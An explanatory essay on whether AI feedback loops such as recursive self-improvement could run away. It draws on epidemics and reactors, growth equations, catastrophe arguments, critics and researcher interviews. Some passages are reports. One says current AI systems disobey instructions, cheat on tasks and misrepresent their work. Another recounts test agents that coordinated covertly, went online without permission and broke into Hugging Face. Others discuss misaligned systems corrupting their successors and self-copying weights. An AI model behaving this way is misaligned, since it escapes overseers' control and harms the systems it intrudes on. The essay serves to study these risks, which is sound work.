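# Could feedback loops in AI run away without human intervention? A comparison with biological feedback loops

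## What is a runaway feedback loop, and which loops in AI could be one?

A feedback loop is a process whose output later becomes an input to the same process. Savings that earn interest are one example, because each year's interest is added to the balance that earns interest the next year. An epidemic is another, because people who catch the disease infect others. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to form such loops too, because the companies that build AI systems use them to write software and earn money that go into the next systems. Some researchers expect one of these loops to run away, meaning that each turn would make the next one larger or faster and nothing in the system would damp it. Others think current AI depends too much on human work and slow-moving industry for that to happen.

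Whether a feedback loop could run away depends on the direction, strength and speed of its feedback. The existence of a loop tells us very little by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists and AI researchers, notes that most technologies arguably have feedback effects and that AI has had them for a long time.

Engineers call feedback positive when it amplifies a change and negative when it counteracts one, whether or not the change is desirable. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker creates positive feedback. The speaker's sound enters the microphone, comes out louder, and enters again, and within a second or so the room fills with a howl. A thermostat creates negative feedback because it switches the heating off when the room gets warm. Most real systems contain both kinds, and even the howl stops getting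 louder once the amplifier reaches its maximum power.

### Amplification and runaway

Epidemiologists measure the strength of a loop by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the UK government explained R to the public in roughly these terms: at an R of 2, each infected person infects two more; at 1, the number of new infections holds steady; and at 0.5, every two infected people produce only one new case. R can describe any loop if we define it as the amount of new effect that each unit of effect produces in the next turn.

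Positive feedback can die out instead of running away. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, part of a US Department of Energy (DOE) training handbook, gives the example of 100 neutrons entering a reactor where each neutron produces an average of 0.6 new ones (R = 0.6). The 100 produce 60, the 60 produce 36, and later generations number 22, 13, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and then none. All the generations total 250 neutrons, or 2.5 times the starting number. For any R below 1, the total is the starting number multiplied by 1/(1 − R), which is 2.5 when R is 0.6.

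If R is 1.1 instead, the 100 become 110, then 121, then 133, with each turn 10% larger than the one before. The tenth turn after the start produces about 259 and the fiftieth about 11,700. The total grows without limit unless something outside the calculation changes R.

The first of these loops amplifies and the second runs away. An amplifying loop can still be very powerful. DOE's *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication*, from the same handbook, gives a multiplier of 71.4 for an R of 0.986, so a source of 1,000 neutrons a second sustains a level of 71,400. But if the source is removed, the neutrons die out. Similarly, an AI tool that multiplied the output of human researchers seventyfold would transform the field, but it would not be a runaway loop if progress still petered out whenever the humans stopped working.

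The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering a nuclear reactor. He thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea gives rise to less than one further idea on average, and the disturbance fades. He thought a small proportion were supercritical, so that one idea sets off a whole theory. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He offered no proof either way, and said the analogy was not a convincing argument.

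How fast a loop grows depends on both R and the generation time, which is how long one turn of the loop takes. The Royal Society's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) gives a rule of thumb for the early phase of an outbreak: the growth rate is about (R − 1) divided by the generation time. It compares HIV, which has an R of around 2 in some populations, with influenza, which has an R of only about 1.3 but spreads much faster because one infection follows another within days rather than months or years. As an illustration, a three-day generation time for influenza gives growth of 10% a day and a doubling about every week, while a one-year generation time for HIV gives a doubling in about eight months. Neutron generations are far shorter. According to training material from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, a neutron's ten-millionth generation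 of descendants appears one second after its birth. A loop with a modest R may therefore leave people less time to react than one with a high R, if its turns are much shorter.

R also falls as an epidemic spreads, because fewer people remain for the virus to infect. The Royal Society's approximation is that transmission stops once 60% of people are immune, if each case would at first produce 2.5 others. Any loop in AI that depends on a limited supply of chips, data or easy unsolved problems may likewise weaken as it uses up that supply.

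### Four shapes of growth

People often describe any rapid rise as "exponential", but the word has an exact meaning, and several arguments about AI depend on it.

Linear growth adds the same amount every turn: x = x₀ + kt, where x is the size after t turns, x₀ is the starting size and k is the amount each turn adds. There is no feedback in a factory that makes ten cars a day and never expands, so its car park fills linearly.

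Exponential growth adds the same percentage every turn, following x = x₀(1 + g)ᵗ, where g is the growth per turn. It can be recognized by its constant doubling time. The loop with an R of 1.1 grows this way, with g equal to 0.1, and doubles in a little over seven turns.

In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The simplest formula is x = x₀/(1 − t/T), which goes to infinity as t approaches T. Suppose two quantities both start at 100 and grow by about 10% in the first turn of the loop. After nine turns, the exponential one has reached 236. The other, with T equal to 10, has reached 1,000, and one turn later its formula has no finite value. Real quantities hit some limit before then, so the formula stops applying, but growth up to that point can be very abrupt.

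Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve. Its growth per turn is g·x·(1 − x/K), where K is a ceiling. While x is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. Percentage growth has halved by the time x reaches half the ceiling, and it almost vanishes near the ceiling. One can infer almost nothing about the ceiling from the early part of the curve, because a run of steady doublings would appear whether the ceiling was ten times today's level or a million times.

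A feedback loop runs away when each turn amplifies the last and nothing limits it, so its growth can be exponential or faster. Cunningham and colleagues apply a stricter standard, self-sustaining acceleration, which requires AI progress to speed up through its own effects while outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stay fixed. The two standards are easy to confuse, partly because the unit of counting changes. In an epidemic, R is the number of new infections each infection causes, and any steady R above 1 produces exponential growth. For AI software, the equivalent number is how many further doublings of quality each doubling brings about, and growth is exponential at exactly 1 and faster than exponential above 1.

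### How a model is made and run

The AI systems in question are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, together with a recipe for using them to turn an input into an output by multiplication and addition. The weights begin as random values. During training, a program feeds the network large amounts of text and other data, measures how far each output is from the target, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats for weeks or months. Further rounds of training reward the network for completing tasks or for giving answers that people prefer. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Running the finished model, which is called inference, does not change them. A system may keep notes of its work and read them later, but the network that reads them is the same as before. Training, inference and experiments with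 new methods all use compute, the processing power of specialised chips, so developers have to divide it between them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments.

A model's weights don't change after training, so running the model does not by itself make it smarter. Any feedback loop therefore has to involve new training, better software around the model, more chips, more machines or more copies of the model.

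### Five candidate loops

The best-known candidate is AI that improves AI software. A model helps to find a better training method or write faster code, the improvement goes into a more capable model, and that model does better research. People call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), though they often disagree on whether the term allows for human involvement (here it does). Each turn of the loop produces algorithmic progress, meaning ways to get more capability from the same chips. A small fix to code can help within days, but an idea that needs a freshly trained model has to wait for the training run, so a full turn takes roughly weeks to months. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, few people now find the overnight "intelligence explosion" of early discussions plausible, because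 experiments and training runs take time. Whether successive turns accelerate or fade depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

A second loop runs through chips. AI can help engineers design better chips, and it can earn revenue that companies spend on more chips. Companies can then use the added compute to train more capable models or run more copies of them. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for the software loop, and reports that leading AI companies have been raising their computing power three- to fourfold a year while their revenues rose four- to fivefold. These figures suggest a loop but do not isolate its effect, because part of the compute is paid for by investors, whose money comes from outside the loop. This loop is also slower than the software loop, because ordering more of an existing chip can take months, and a new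 design or factory takes years.

Machines could also build more machines. If robots could staff the mines, power plants and factories needed to make robots, the economy could use its output to expand its own workforce, which it cannot do today. Doubling both factories and workers roughly doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale, but doubling factories alone adds much less. *The Industrial Explosion*, from the Oxford research institute Forethought, explains that this loop should lag behind software because a company can run millions of copies of a powerful model once it has trained it, but would need years to build a million humanoid robots even with a perfect design. A calculation Forethought presented on its podcast, based on tables of what each industry buys from the others, gives a doubling roughly every year if labour were free. 80,000 Hours cites a model from the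 research group Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots at under $10,000 each bring growth of 30% a year, or a doubling about every two and a half years. Both estimates assume robots that can do the work, which nobody has built yet.

Among AI feedback loops, programs that copy themselves are the most like an infection. The program spreads, including the model's weights, and R is the number of new working copies that each copy sets up before someone deletes it. Each turn of the loop could be short. A one-terabyte file, a plausible size for a large model's weights, takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. Finding a machine with suitable chips, getting access to it and starting the program there may take far longer. Copying doesn't make the program more capable, and the copies eventually compete for existing machines unless someone or something supplies more hardware.

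Unlike the others, the last candidate, selection among AI systems, may not increase the total of anything. The loop passes on traits, and those of variants that leave more copies or successors become more common. A variant that leaves 10% more copies per turn than its rivals will grow from 1% of the population to half of it in about 48 turns, even if the population never grows. Turing drew the parallel with evolution when he proposed trying out one learning machine after another, but in his version the experimenter's judgment took the place of natural selection. Where developers choose which model to build on, a turn lasts as long as a model generation, usually months. Among programs that varied as they copied themselves, a turn could be as short as the time needed to make a copy.

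These loops affect one another. Better software makes each chip more useful, research runs on chips, and robots might one day build the chip factories. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add up the strengths of the separate loops in their model, so loops too weak to accelerate alone may accelerate together.

### What "without human intervention" can mean

The phrase "without human intervention" has at least three meanings, and people who disagree about runaway AI are sometimes just using different ones. It can mean that no person decides each step, that the loop needs no human labour or supplies, or that no person can stop it.

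Suppose a company leaves an AI system running over a weekend to improve some training code. The system proposes a change, tests it by training a small model, keeps the change if the model does better, and repeats. The loop runs without human intervention in the sense that no person decides the individual steps. But it still depends on chips that people made, a building they maintain, and a power grid they operate, and an engineer can stop it with one command. All of this would remain true even if every improvement led to a larger one.

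Whether a loop needs human labour is a separate question from whether people can stop it. When several companies race to build better AI, people make the investment decisions and do much of the work, but no single company can end the race by dropping out. A group of machines that mined, manufactured and repaired everything they needed could run without human labour and still have a working off switch.

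## Why do some researchers see a runaway loop as the main route to catastrophe?

Even a loop that ran away would not have to harm anyone. If the systems it produced did what people wanted, it might bring medical cures forward by decades. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means and why some fear it*, notes that recursive self-improvement is not a danger by itself, and that safety researchers fear it in combination with rogue systems and a lack of human control. So the argument that a loop leads to catastrophe needs more than the loop. In full, it has five premises:

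1. AI systems come to do most or all of the research that produces better AI systems.
2. Each system speeds up work on the next by enough to outweigh whatever slows the research down.
3. The systems' abilities grow faster than people's ability to understand and correct them.
4. Some of the systems have aims that conflict with human interests.
5. Those systems gain so much power that people cannot undo what they do.

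"Catastrophe" covers several outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between human extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They also warn that evidence for one step of such an argument does not support the whole. As an illustration, if each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 33%. Someone can therefore find every step likely and still think the conclusion is probably false.

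### How the argument developed

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the classic version of this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument implicitly relies on repetition, with the first system building a second, which builds a third. Good's reasoning makes the first step plausible but doesn't settle whether later steps would be as large or as quick.

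Good thought the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. Yudkowsky later defined an intelligence explosion as a process in which thinking about how to think better raises the return on further thinking of that kind. He also popularized the idea of a "seed AI", a system whose ability to improve itself would set off the explosion.

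More recent versions of the argument require only an AI system that can do the work of an AI researcher, whereas Good's requires one that beats people at everything.

### The September 2026 paper

The most prominent recent statement is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026).

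Chan and colleagues concentrate on the software loop, and treat models that improve at research as a larger and faster research workforce.

The automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, which Chan and colleagues say could be about ten times too high or too low. Leading AI companies now employ a few thousand. But the estimate assumes that a model as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models. It also counts only how much the models could write, and 20 million researchers who all needed computing power for experiments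 would spend most of their time waiting for it.

Chan and colleagues also discuss frictions that could slow a loop: good ideas get harder to find, experiments use up compute, training needs data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. They call the evidence that a loop could overcome these frictions preliminary and sometimes mixed. On the central estimates they use, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else got in the way. However, those estimates cover three areas of AI research, and in two of them the uncertainty range includes values at which progress would fade. They also say that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

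They describe three dangers. AI abilities could advance faster than society can adapt, people could lose oversight of the research, and whoever controlled the leading systems could escape the checks that other companies, states or branches of government now provide. But they also say that AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally, which would give people more time. Even a generally superhuman system might have to wait for experiments, materials and regulators. They argue for preparing for a runaway loop because it is possible, and do not claim that it is the main route to catastrophe.

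### Why speed could be dangerous

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, briefly suggests four reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous.

Ord expects the loop to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. A company might build more capable models much faster while its safety research, its internal deliberation and the public's understanding lag behind. Chan and colleagues give an example from biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. In computer security, attackers and defenders may keep pace with each other because both can work at the speed of software. The strength of Ord's point therefore varies by field, and it also depends on how much of the safety research AI can do.

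A single misaligned system, meaning one whose aims differ from what its developers intended, could also deliberately corrupt its successors if it writes their training code and chooses their data. A flawed model does not automatically have that opportunity when people build the next one. The danger would exist even if each generation took five years, although people would then have longer to notice it.

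Ord's other two reasons follow from faster progress. If companies kept releasing models at the same intervals, each release would bring a larger jump in ability, and society would lose the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. The leader's advantage would also grow, which could let the winner take everything. At ten times today's pace, a company three months ahead of its rival would have a lead worth two and a half years of today's progress.

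All of these dangers could arise even if the loop eventually stopped running away. A year-long burst of acceleration could still enlarge the leader's advantage and leave safety work behind.

### The critics' case, premise by premise

All five premises are partly empirical, but researchers can directly test only the claim that AI is taking over AI research. The other four are about systems that do not yet exist and how people would respond to them.

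In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that recent progress is weaker evidence about automated research than it seems. Much of the improvement in coding and mathematics comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check. The training reinforces whatever text led the model to a correct answer. This works well for code, but there is no answer key for deciding which questions are worth asking. Salvaggio also doubts that many copies of one model can supply the variety of ideas a self-improving system needs. He expects the copies to converge and repeat themselves, which he compares to the howl of microphone feedback.

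His best evidence is a 2026 experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers, but not the papers, and asked the human authors to judge the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they failed to change course when an approach was plainly not working. A research loop that ran without people would need to judge when to change course. The experiment covered only two papers, though, so we can't tell from it how common or lasting this weakness is.

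John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, accepts that a loop exists. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), he says developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. He says attempts to have models train better models have produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. That record is consistent with a loop that amplifies human work without running away.

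Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, replies in the same report that companies are now much closer to big leaps. He points to the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI does, but that growth doesn't show how much each improvement helps with the next. Chan and colleagues have a better answer to Salvaggio, which is that AI research itself has many clear measures of success. An agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the resulting model improves. A model with poor research judgment might still drive the loop if enough small, checkable improvements can do the job of a few original ideas, though nobody has yet shown that they can.

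Earlier critics, including the AI researcher François Chollet, also dispute the claim that each system will speed up the next enough to cause a runaway loop. Chollet argues that diminishing returns and other constraints prevent an intelligence explosion.

Other critics question whether AI would outrun society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful inventions take decades to change the world because organizations have to learn how to use them. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganize around electric motors. On this view, society would still have time to respond to rapid progress in the laboratory. Jedlička adds in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people would resist. He criticizes a model in which AI improves itself until it reaches a singularity, a threshold of runaway progress, and only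 limited resources can disrupt it. Real societies have strikes, elections, panics and political movements, any of which could act as negative feedback.

These objections are strong against the idea that AI would transform the whole economy overnight. They are weaker against the idea of a loop inside an AI company, which already has the computers, the staff and the motive to use its own models immediately. Outsiders also can't resist automation they don't know about, and Chan and colleagues warn that much of it could happen without anyone outside seeing it.

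The premise about harmful aims does not require an AI to hate people. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that having more resources or staying switched on can help a system complete many different tasks, so it might seek these things without valuing them for their own sake. But they stress that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI would necessarily seek power. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. This makes it harder to assume that AI systems will behave well, but cheating on a task is very different from planning to take power.

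Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from the ability to change the world. A highly intelligent system would still need money, machines, access or human help to gain decisive power. A defender of the argument can reply that an AI system might acquire these over the internet, but that is a separate claim that intelligence alone does not establish.

### What 25 AI researchers said

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had worked at one before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

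The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found people through searches for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, at workshops, and through referrals and personal contacts. They looked for people who disagreed, but researchers who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept.

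In interviews lasting 40 to 60 minutes, participants were asked how AI would accelerate AI research, whether they expected an intelligence explosion, how companies would use such systems, and how worried they themselves were about automated research compared with other AI risks. "Severe and urgent" is the researchers' summary of what participants said, not an option anyone chose from a scale. The researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the transcripts for their chart of how seriously participants took the risk. Field alone developed the categories for the wider analysis, so the study does not show whether another person would have sorted the answers differently.

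In 18 interviews, participants said automated research would amplify other AI risks. One said, "It just speeds up other threat models." The interviewers had asked about amplification, which may have encouraged this answer. Participants in 17 interviews worried that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Yet technical doubts about explosive growth also came up in 16 interviews, though only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Many participants evidently worried about the loop without being confident that it would run away.

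Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier skeptical predictions fail. Skeptics countered that these companies depend on investors and have reasons to exaggerate. Both could be right, and we can't tell from 25 interviews which effect is larger.

### Catastrophe without a runaway loop

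Some AI catastrophes would not require a runaway loop. People could deliberately use AI to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the system might work exactly as its makers intended. Ordinary, steady progress could produce more capable models that would make such attacks worse. Extinction is much harder to explain than mass death, however, because people live in many different places and some would probably adapt and survive.

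A gradual loss of human influence is a very different route to catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers and taxpayers. If AI did the work more cheaply, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept people in charge might lose to competitors that put AI in charge. This could continue until people had no realistic way to regain control, without any sudden jump in AI ability or any plan by AI systems to seize power.

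This account also includes feedback loops. AI companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, then use the new laws to get richer. But these loops run between the economy, culture and the state, and do not need AI to improve itself at an accelerating rate. Jedlička mainly objects that Kulveit and colleagues count the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would counteract it, such as organized opposition. This objection weakens the claim that the slide is likely, though opposition might fail.

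AI systems could also conceivably take power without a runaway loop. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely or connect them to important decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents computer-security tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident was nowhere near a takeover, but it shows that people can lose control of a group of agents without the agents having to improve themselves.

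A runaway loop is also not sufficient for catastrophe. If it produced systems that people could understand and correct, and no one used them to seize power, fast progress might be disruptive without being catastrophic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, treats AI takeover as one of many challenges that a period of fast progress could bring, along with great benefits.

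The evidence best supports treating the loop as an aggravating factor. Suppose AI would make a dangerous virus easy to design in eight years at today's pace, and a country needs five years to build enough vaccine factories, which leaves three years to spare. If AI progress runs four times faster, the danger arrives in two years and the factories are three years late, unless AI speeds up construction too. The loop removes the time to prepare, although it creates neither the virus nor the wish to use it.

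A runaway loop could be the "main" route to catastrophe in two senses. It could be the most probable route, but nobody has the reliable figures needed to compare its probability with those of misuse, gradual disempowerment and slower takeovers. It could also be the factor that makes the largest number of other dangers worse, which is easier to defend and closer to what most of the 25 researchers described. The loop matters most to scenarios in which a system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything people have tested, and least to gradual disempowerment, which could happen at a steady pace.

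The expectation of a runaway loop could also do harm, for example by starting a war over data centers, even if the research inside them was about to stall. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could be tempted to strike first if it thought a rival might gain a decisive military lead.

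## When would AI research done by AI speed itself up?

A runaway research loop requires each AI system to speed up work on the next by enough to outweigh whatever slows research down. Human research has the same opposing effects. Inventions help people invent more, but people tend to find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. Economists have studied for decades which effect is stronger, and most of the recent models of AI progress use their equations.

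### The basic research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the most widely used of these equations in 1995, to describe technological progress in general:

growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left-hand side is the amount A gains in a year, not the percentage. The symbols mean the following:

- A is the level of technology. For AI software it usually stands for efficiency, so A doubles when developers can get the same performance from half the compute.
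- L is research labour, the number of researchers at work.
- δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) is how well extra researchers add up. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At 0.7, they make it only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate work or get in each other's way.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas become harder to find. At 0, a team of fixed size would improve technology by the same percentage every year. At 0.5, the team's percentage progress halves each time technology becomes four times as good.

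If L stays the same, any β above 0 makes percentage growth fall over time. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown exponentially too.

AI changes this because better software can itself add researchers. If a company's AI systems can do research as well as people, and its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research labour is then L = C × A, where C is the compute available for running AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L turns L^λ into C^λ × A^λ. The equation now contains A^λ multiplied by A^(1 − β), and multiplying powers means adding their exponents:

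growth of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ − β). With a fixed stock of chips, progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the exponent on A is 1.2, and the growth rate rises by about 15% with every doubling of efficiency. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months, and all ten take less than six years. If β is 0.9 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and the growth rate falls by about 13% with every doubling. The tenth doubling then takes about three and a half years, and all ten take about twenty. AI does all the research in both cases, which differ only in how quickly the ideas run out.

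80,000 Hours states the test more plainly as whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. Under Jones's equation, if β is 0.5, permanently doubling the effort eventually makes A about 2.6 times as high as it would otherwise have been, but if β is 0.9, only about 1.7 times as high.

People disagree about which case AI resembles. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from evidence on past research that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks we should consider rapid growth to far beyond human intelligence unlikely unless stronger evidence emerges. One of his reasons, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, is that people make the easiest innovations first, so later ones are harder.

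The equation also leaves a lot out. Ord points out that when A means efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with no increase in the AI researchers' intelligence. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since a company could also use those researchers to make smarter systems. But the equation may also make the loop look stronger than it is, because it has no term for experiments or data and its simple powers of A never reach a ceiling.

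### Adding up the loops

Better algorithms can help research through several feedback loops at once. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link in a loop with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength. For example, if 1% better algorithms make models 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capable models speed up algorithm research by 0.5%, the loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. They then add up the strengths of all the loops. Progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds 1.

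The threshold is 1 because the percentage growth rate rises only if the yearly gain in A rises by a larger percentage than A does. If both rise by 1%, the growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. Below 1, the yearly gain may still rise, but the growth rate falls.

Jones's equation with AI researchers contains two loops. Existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find, with a strength of 1 − β, and more efficient software supplies more AI labour, with a strength of λ. The two strengths add up to 1 + λ − β, which gives the same 1.2 and 0.8 as before. Cunningham and colleagues note that in traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, existing ideas affect new ones with a strength well below 1, so AI labour or some other loop would have to make up the difference.

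Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee acceleration, contrary to what Good's argument implies. Acceleration depends on how much further research each improvement makes possible, regardless of who does the research. A laboratory with no human researchers would still slow down if β were 0.9 and λ were 0.7. Replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers would give it a large one-time boost, so it might make a great deal of progress first, but its growth rate would fall from that higher level.

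Even a total above 1 may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of making a model more than others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost from $100 million to $55 million, and making it a thousand times cheaper cuts the total to just over $50 million. The other process then accounts for nearly all the cost, and progress stalls until AI can improve that one too. Some improvements also have low ceilings. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

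The acceleration could also be narrow. The loop needs only the abilities that help with algorithm research, so AI might improve faster and faster at optimizing code, and at other work that a program can check, while its usefulness in the rest of the economy rises slowly. Cunningham and colleagues also count the loops that run through revenue, chips and data. These loops take longer to complete, but they can push the total above 1 when the software loop alone cannot.

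This approach works for loops of almost any shape, but it requires measuring the elasticities, and the effect of better models on research is the hardest to measure. The condition also doesn't include generation time, so we can use it to predict whether growth would accelerate, but not whether each turn of the loop takes a week or a year.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, does include the delay. He follows one small extra improvement in a model's research ability and asks whether its effects grow or shrink over successive development cycles. That depends on a reproduction number, χa/σ. The recursive gain, a, is how much a better model could raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. χ (chi) is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration, training and deployment.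 σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder.

If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, the reproduction number is 0.75, and the effects of the improvement die away. If the company gets better at checking the AI's ideas and building them into its next model, so that χ rises to 0.8, the number becomes 1.2 and the effects grow, even though the current model is no smarter. χ does not measure how little people are involved, since a team that reviews AI proposals quickly and well may have a higher χ than a fully autonomous system whose proposals mostly fail their tests.

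Burtsev's reproduction number agrees with the older equation. If every doubling of efficiency counts as an equal step, the gain that reaches the next system is λ and the rising difficulty is β. The two earlier examples then have reproduction numbers of 1.4 and about 0.78.

Progress can be fast even when the reproduction number is below 1. In Burtsev's basic model, a company that doubles its research throughput with more staff and chips makes progress twice as fast. Its reproduction number stays the same because it benefits from improvements sooner but also uses up the easy ideas sooner. A rich company at 0.5 could easily outpace a poor one at 1.2. In one of his simulations, the number never reaches 1, yet feedback brings his threshold for general AI forward from 24 years to about 21, and his threshold for superintelligence from 96 years to 74. He chose the settings to illustrate the mechanism,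 not to forecast dates. Since feedback can speed up progress without running away, a steep rise in benchmark scores isn't enough to tell whether a loop is running away. A loop that has only just passed 1 may also look like ordinary progress for some time.

The delay limits how fast the effects can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a development cycle takes half a year, each cycle multiplies the effect of a disturbance by at most 1.5. The effect then takes at least 1.7 cycles, or about 10 months, to double, however many chips or researchers the company adds. To go faster, the company would have to raise the reproduction number or shorten the cycle. With a three-month cycle, the minimum doubling time would fall to about five months.

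Each unit of improvement can also lead to more than one further unit across several laboratories, even if it leads to less than one within each laboratory. Suppose each unit of improvement in one of two laboratories leads to 0.8 units in the same laboratory in the next cycle and 0.3 in the other, which reads its papers and hires some of its staff. If one laboratory makes an improvement worth 10 units, the next cycle brings 8 units there and 3 in the other, for a total of 11. The total in the following cycle is 12.1. Without the exchange, the original 10 units would have led to 8 and then 6.4. Measuring the loop inside a single company could therefore miss a runaway in the industry as a whole.

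Burtsev's simulations also show a loop running away for a while and then stopping. With his settings and a at 3, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, rises to about 1.06 as more of each gain gets through the pipeline, and falls below 1 again well before capability reaches half of its assumed limit. A major discovery could raise that limit and start another episode. However, nobody has measured a, χ and σ for a real AI company. The main simulations ignore physical limits, and when he adds a chip shortage, it limits which systems a company can deploy but doesn't change the reproduction number. If a lack of chips for experiments slowed the research itself, the model would need a lower χ or a longer delay to represent it.

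### Why the turns would have to keep getting shorter

When the exponent in the research equation is 1.2, growth is faster than exponential, and the formula goes to infinity in a finite time (a vertical asymptote). If the first doubling takes one year, this happens after about 7.7 years.

Ord shows that the asymptote depends on treating feedback as continuous. A real loop proceeds in steps, because a company has to finish an improvement before it can use it to find the next. A finite number of finite steps can't produce an infinite value. Suppose each loop takes exactly one year and increases A by A squared. If A starts at 1, it would be 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. A would grow far faster than exponentially but still be finite on every date.

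Ord's theorem gives two conditions for a vertical asymptote. The generation times must have a finite sum, so that infinitely many generations fit into a limited period, and the sum of the improvements must grow without limit. The improvements may shrink from one generation to the next, but the generation times must shrink quickly enough. Times of 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't shrink quickly enough, because their sum eventually passes any number of years.

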